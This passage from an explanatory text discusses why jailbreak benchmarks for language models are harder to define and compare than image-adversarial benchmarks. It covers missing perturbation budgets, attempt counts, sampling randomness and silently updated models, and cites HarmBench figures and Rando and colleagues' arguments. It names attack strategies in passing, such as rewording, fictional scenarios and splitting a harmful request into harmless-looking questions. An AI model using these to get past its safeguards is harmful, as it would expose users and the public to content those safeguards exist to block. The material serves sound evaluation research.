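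These experiments date from early 2024 and used models that are now several generations old, so they do not show how well attacks on today's open models predict the behaviour of today's closed ones.

### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate than small changes to images. They base this largely on three things that image benchmarks have and chatbot benchmarks lack.

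Language-model attack benchmarks lack an agreed perturbation budget. An image attack must keep the picture recognisable, but there are answers a chatbot should never give, whatever the prompt, so an attack may use any prompt. Without a budget, there is no fixed region to search, no curve of robustness against perturbation size, and no agreement on which prompts count as valid attacks. For example, a model that repeats harmful text supplied by the attacker has revealed nothing new.

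Benchmarks can limit the number of attempts instead, but they rarely use the same limit. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − 0.99ᴷ

which is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. In an experiment on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack based on rewording led the fictional-scenario attack by 32 points. After they changed the number of answers allowed to each, and the way the rewording attack searched, it trailed by 50.

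Chatbots also have no single correct output, since many refusals are acceptable and many answers are harmful. A chatbot normally generates its words partly at random. HarmBench and JailbreakBench switch this randomness off to make results repeatable, but ordinary users do not. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 unaltered requests 100 times each with randomness on. Their Qwen3 judge classified at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests, although unaltered requests had a 0% success rate against the model in the main test.

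Finally, target models can change. HarmBench tested two dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 24.5% of requests with the June 2023 version and 2.8% with the November version, while the success rate of unaltered requests rose from 21.3% to 33.0%. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update closed models without announcing it, in which case two such results would seem to contradict each other. Open weights don't change, but researchers can lose access to them, as Maple and colleagues did with two of their ten selected targets when a hosting company changed its catalogue.

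Rando and colleagues add that automated attacks are weaker for text than for images, and that human experts still find the most damaging prompts. A benchmark that uses only automated attacks can therefore greatly overestimate worst-case robustness. As with images, the first evaluations of several published defences overestimated their robustness, as stronger attacks later showed.

Their paper also answers several objections. One is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images correctly, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard even to define what the model must never reveal. Another objection is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but see little improvement in the worst case.

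The strongest objection is that researchers could have invented a budget for text, such as a maximum prompt length, but chose the harder problem of studying realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating a real danger is worthwhile even when nobody can measure it precisely. For scientific progress, though, they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, like those that ℓp budgets provided for images. The MLCommons benchmark takes a smaller step in this direction by judging answers against a published standard that a separate safety benchmark already uses. This makes the definition of harm more consistent but doesn't limit the attacker's choice of prompt.
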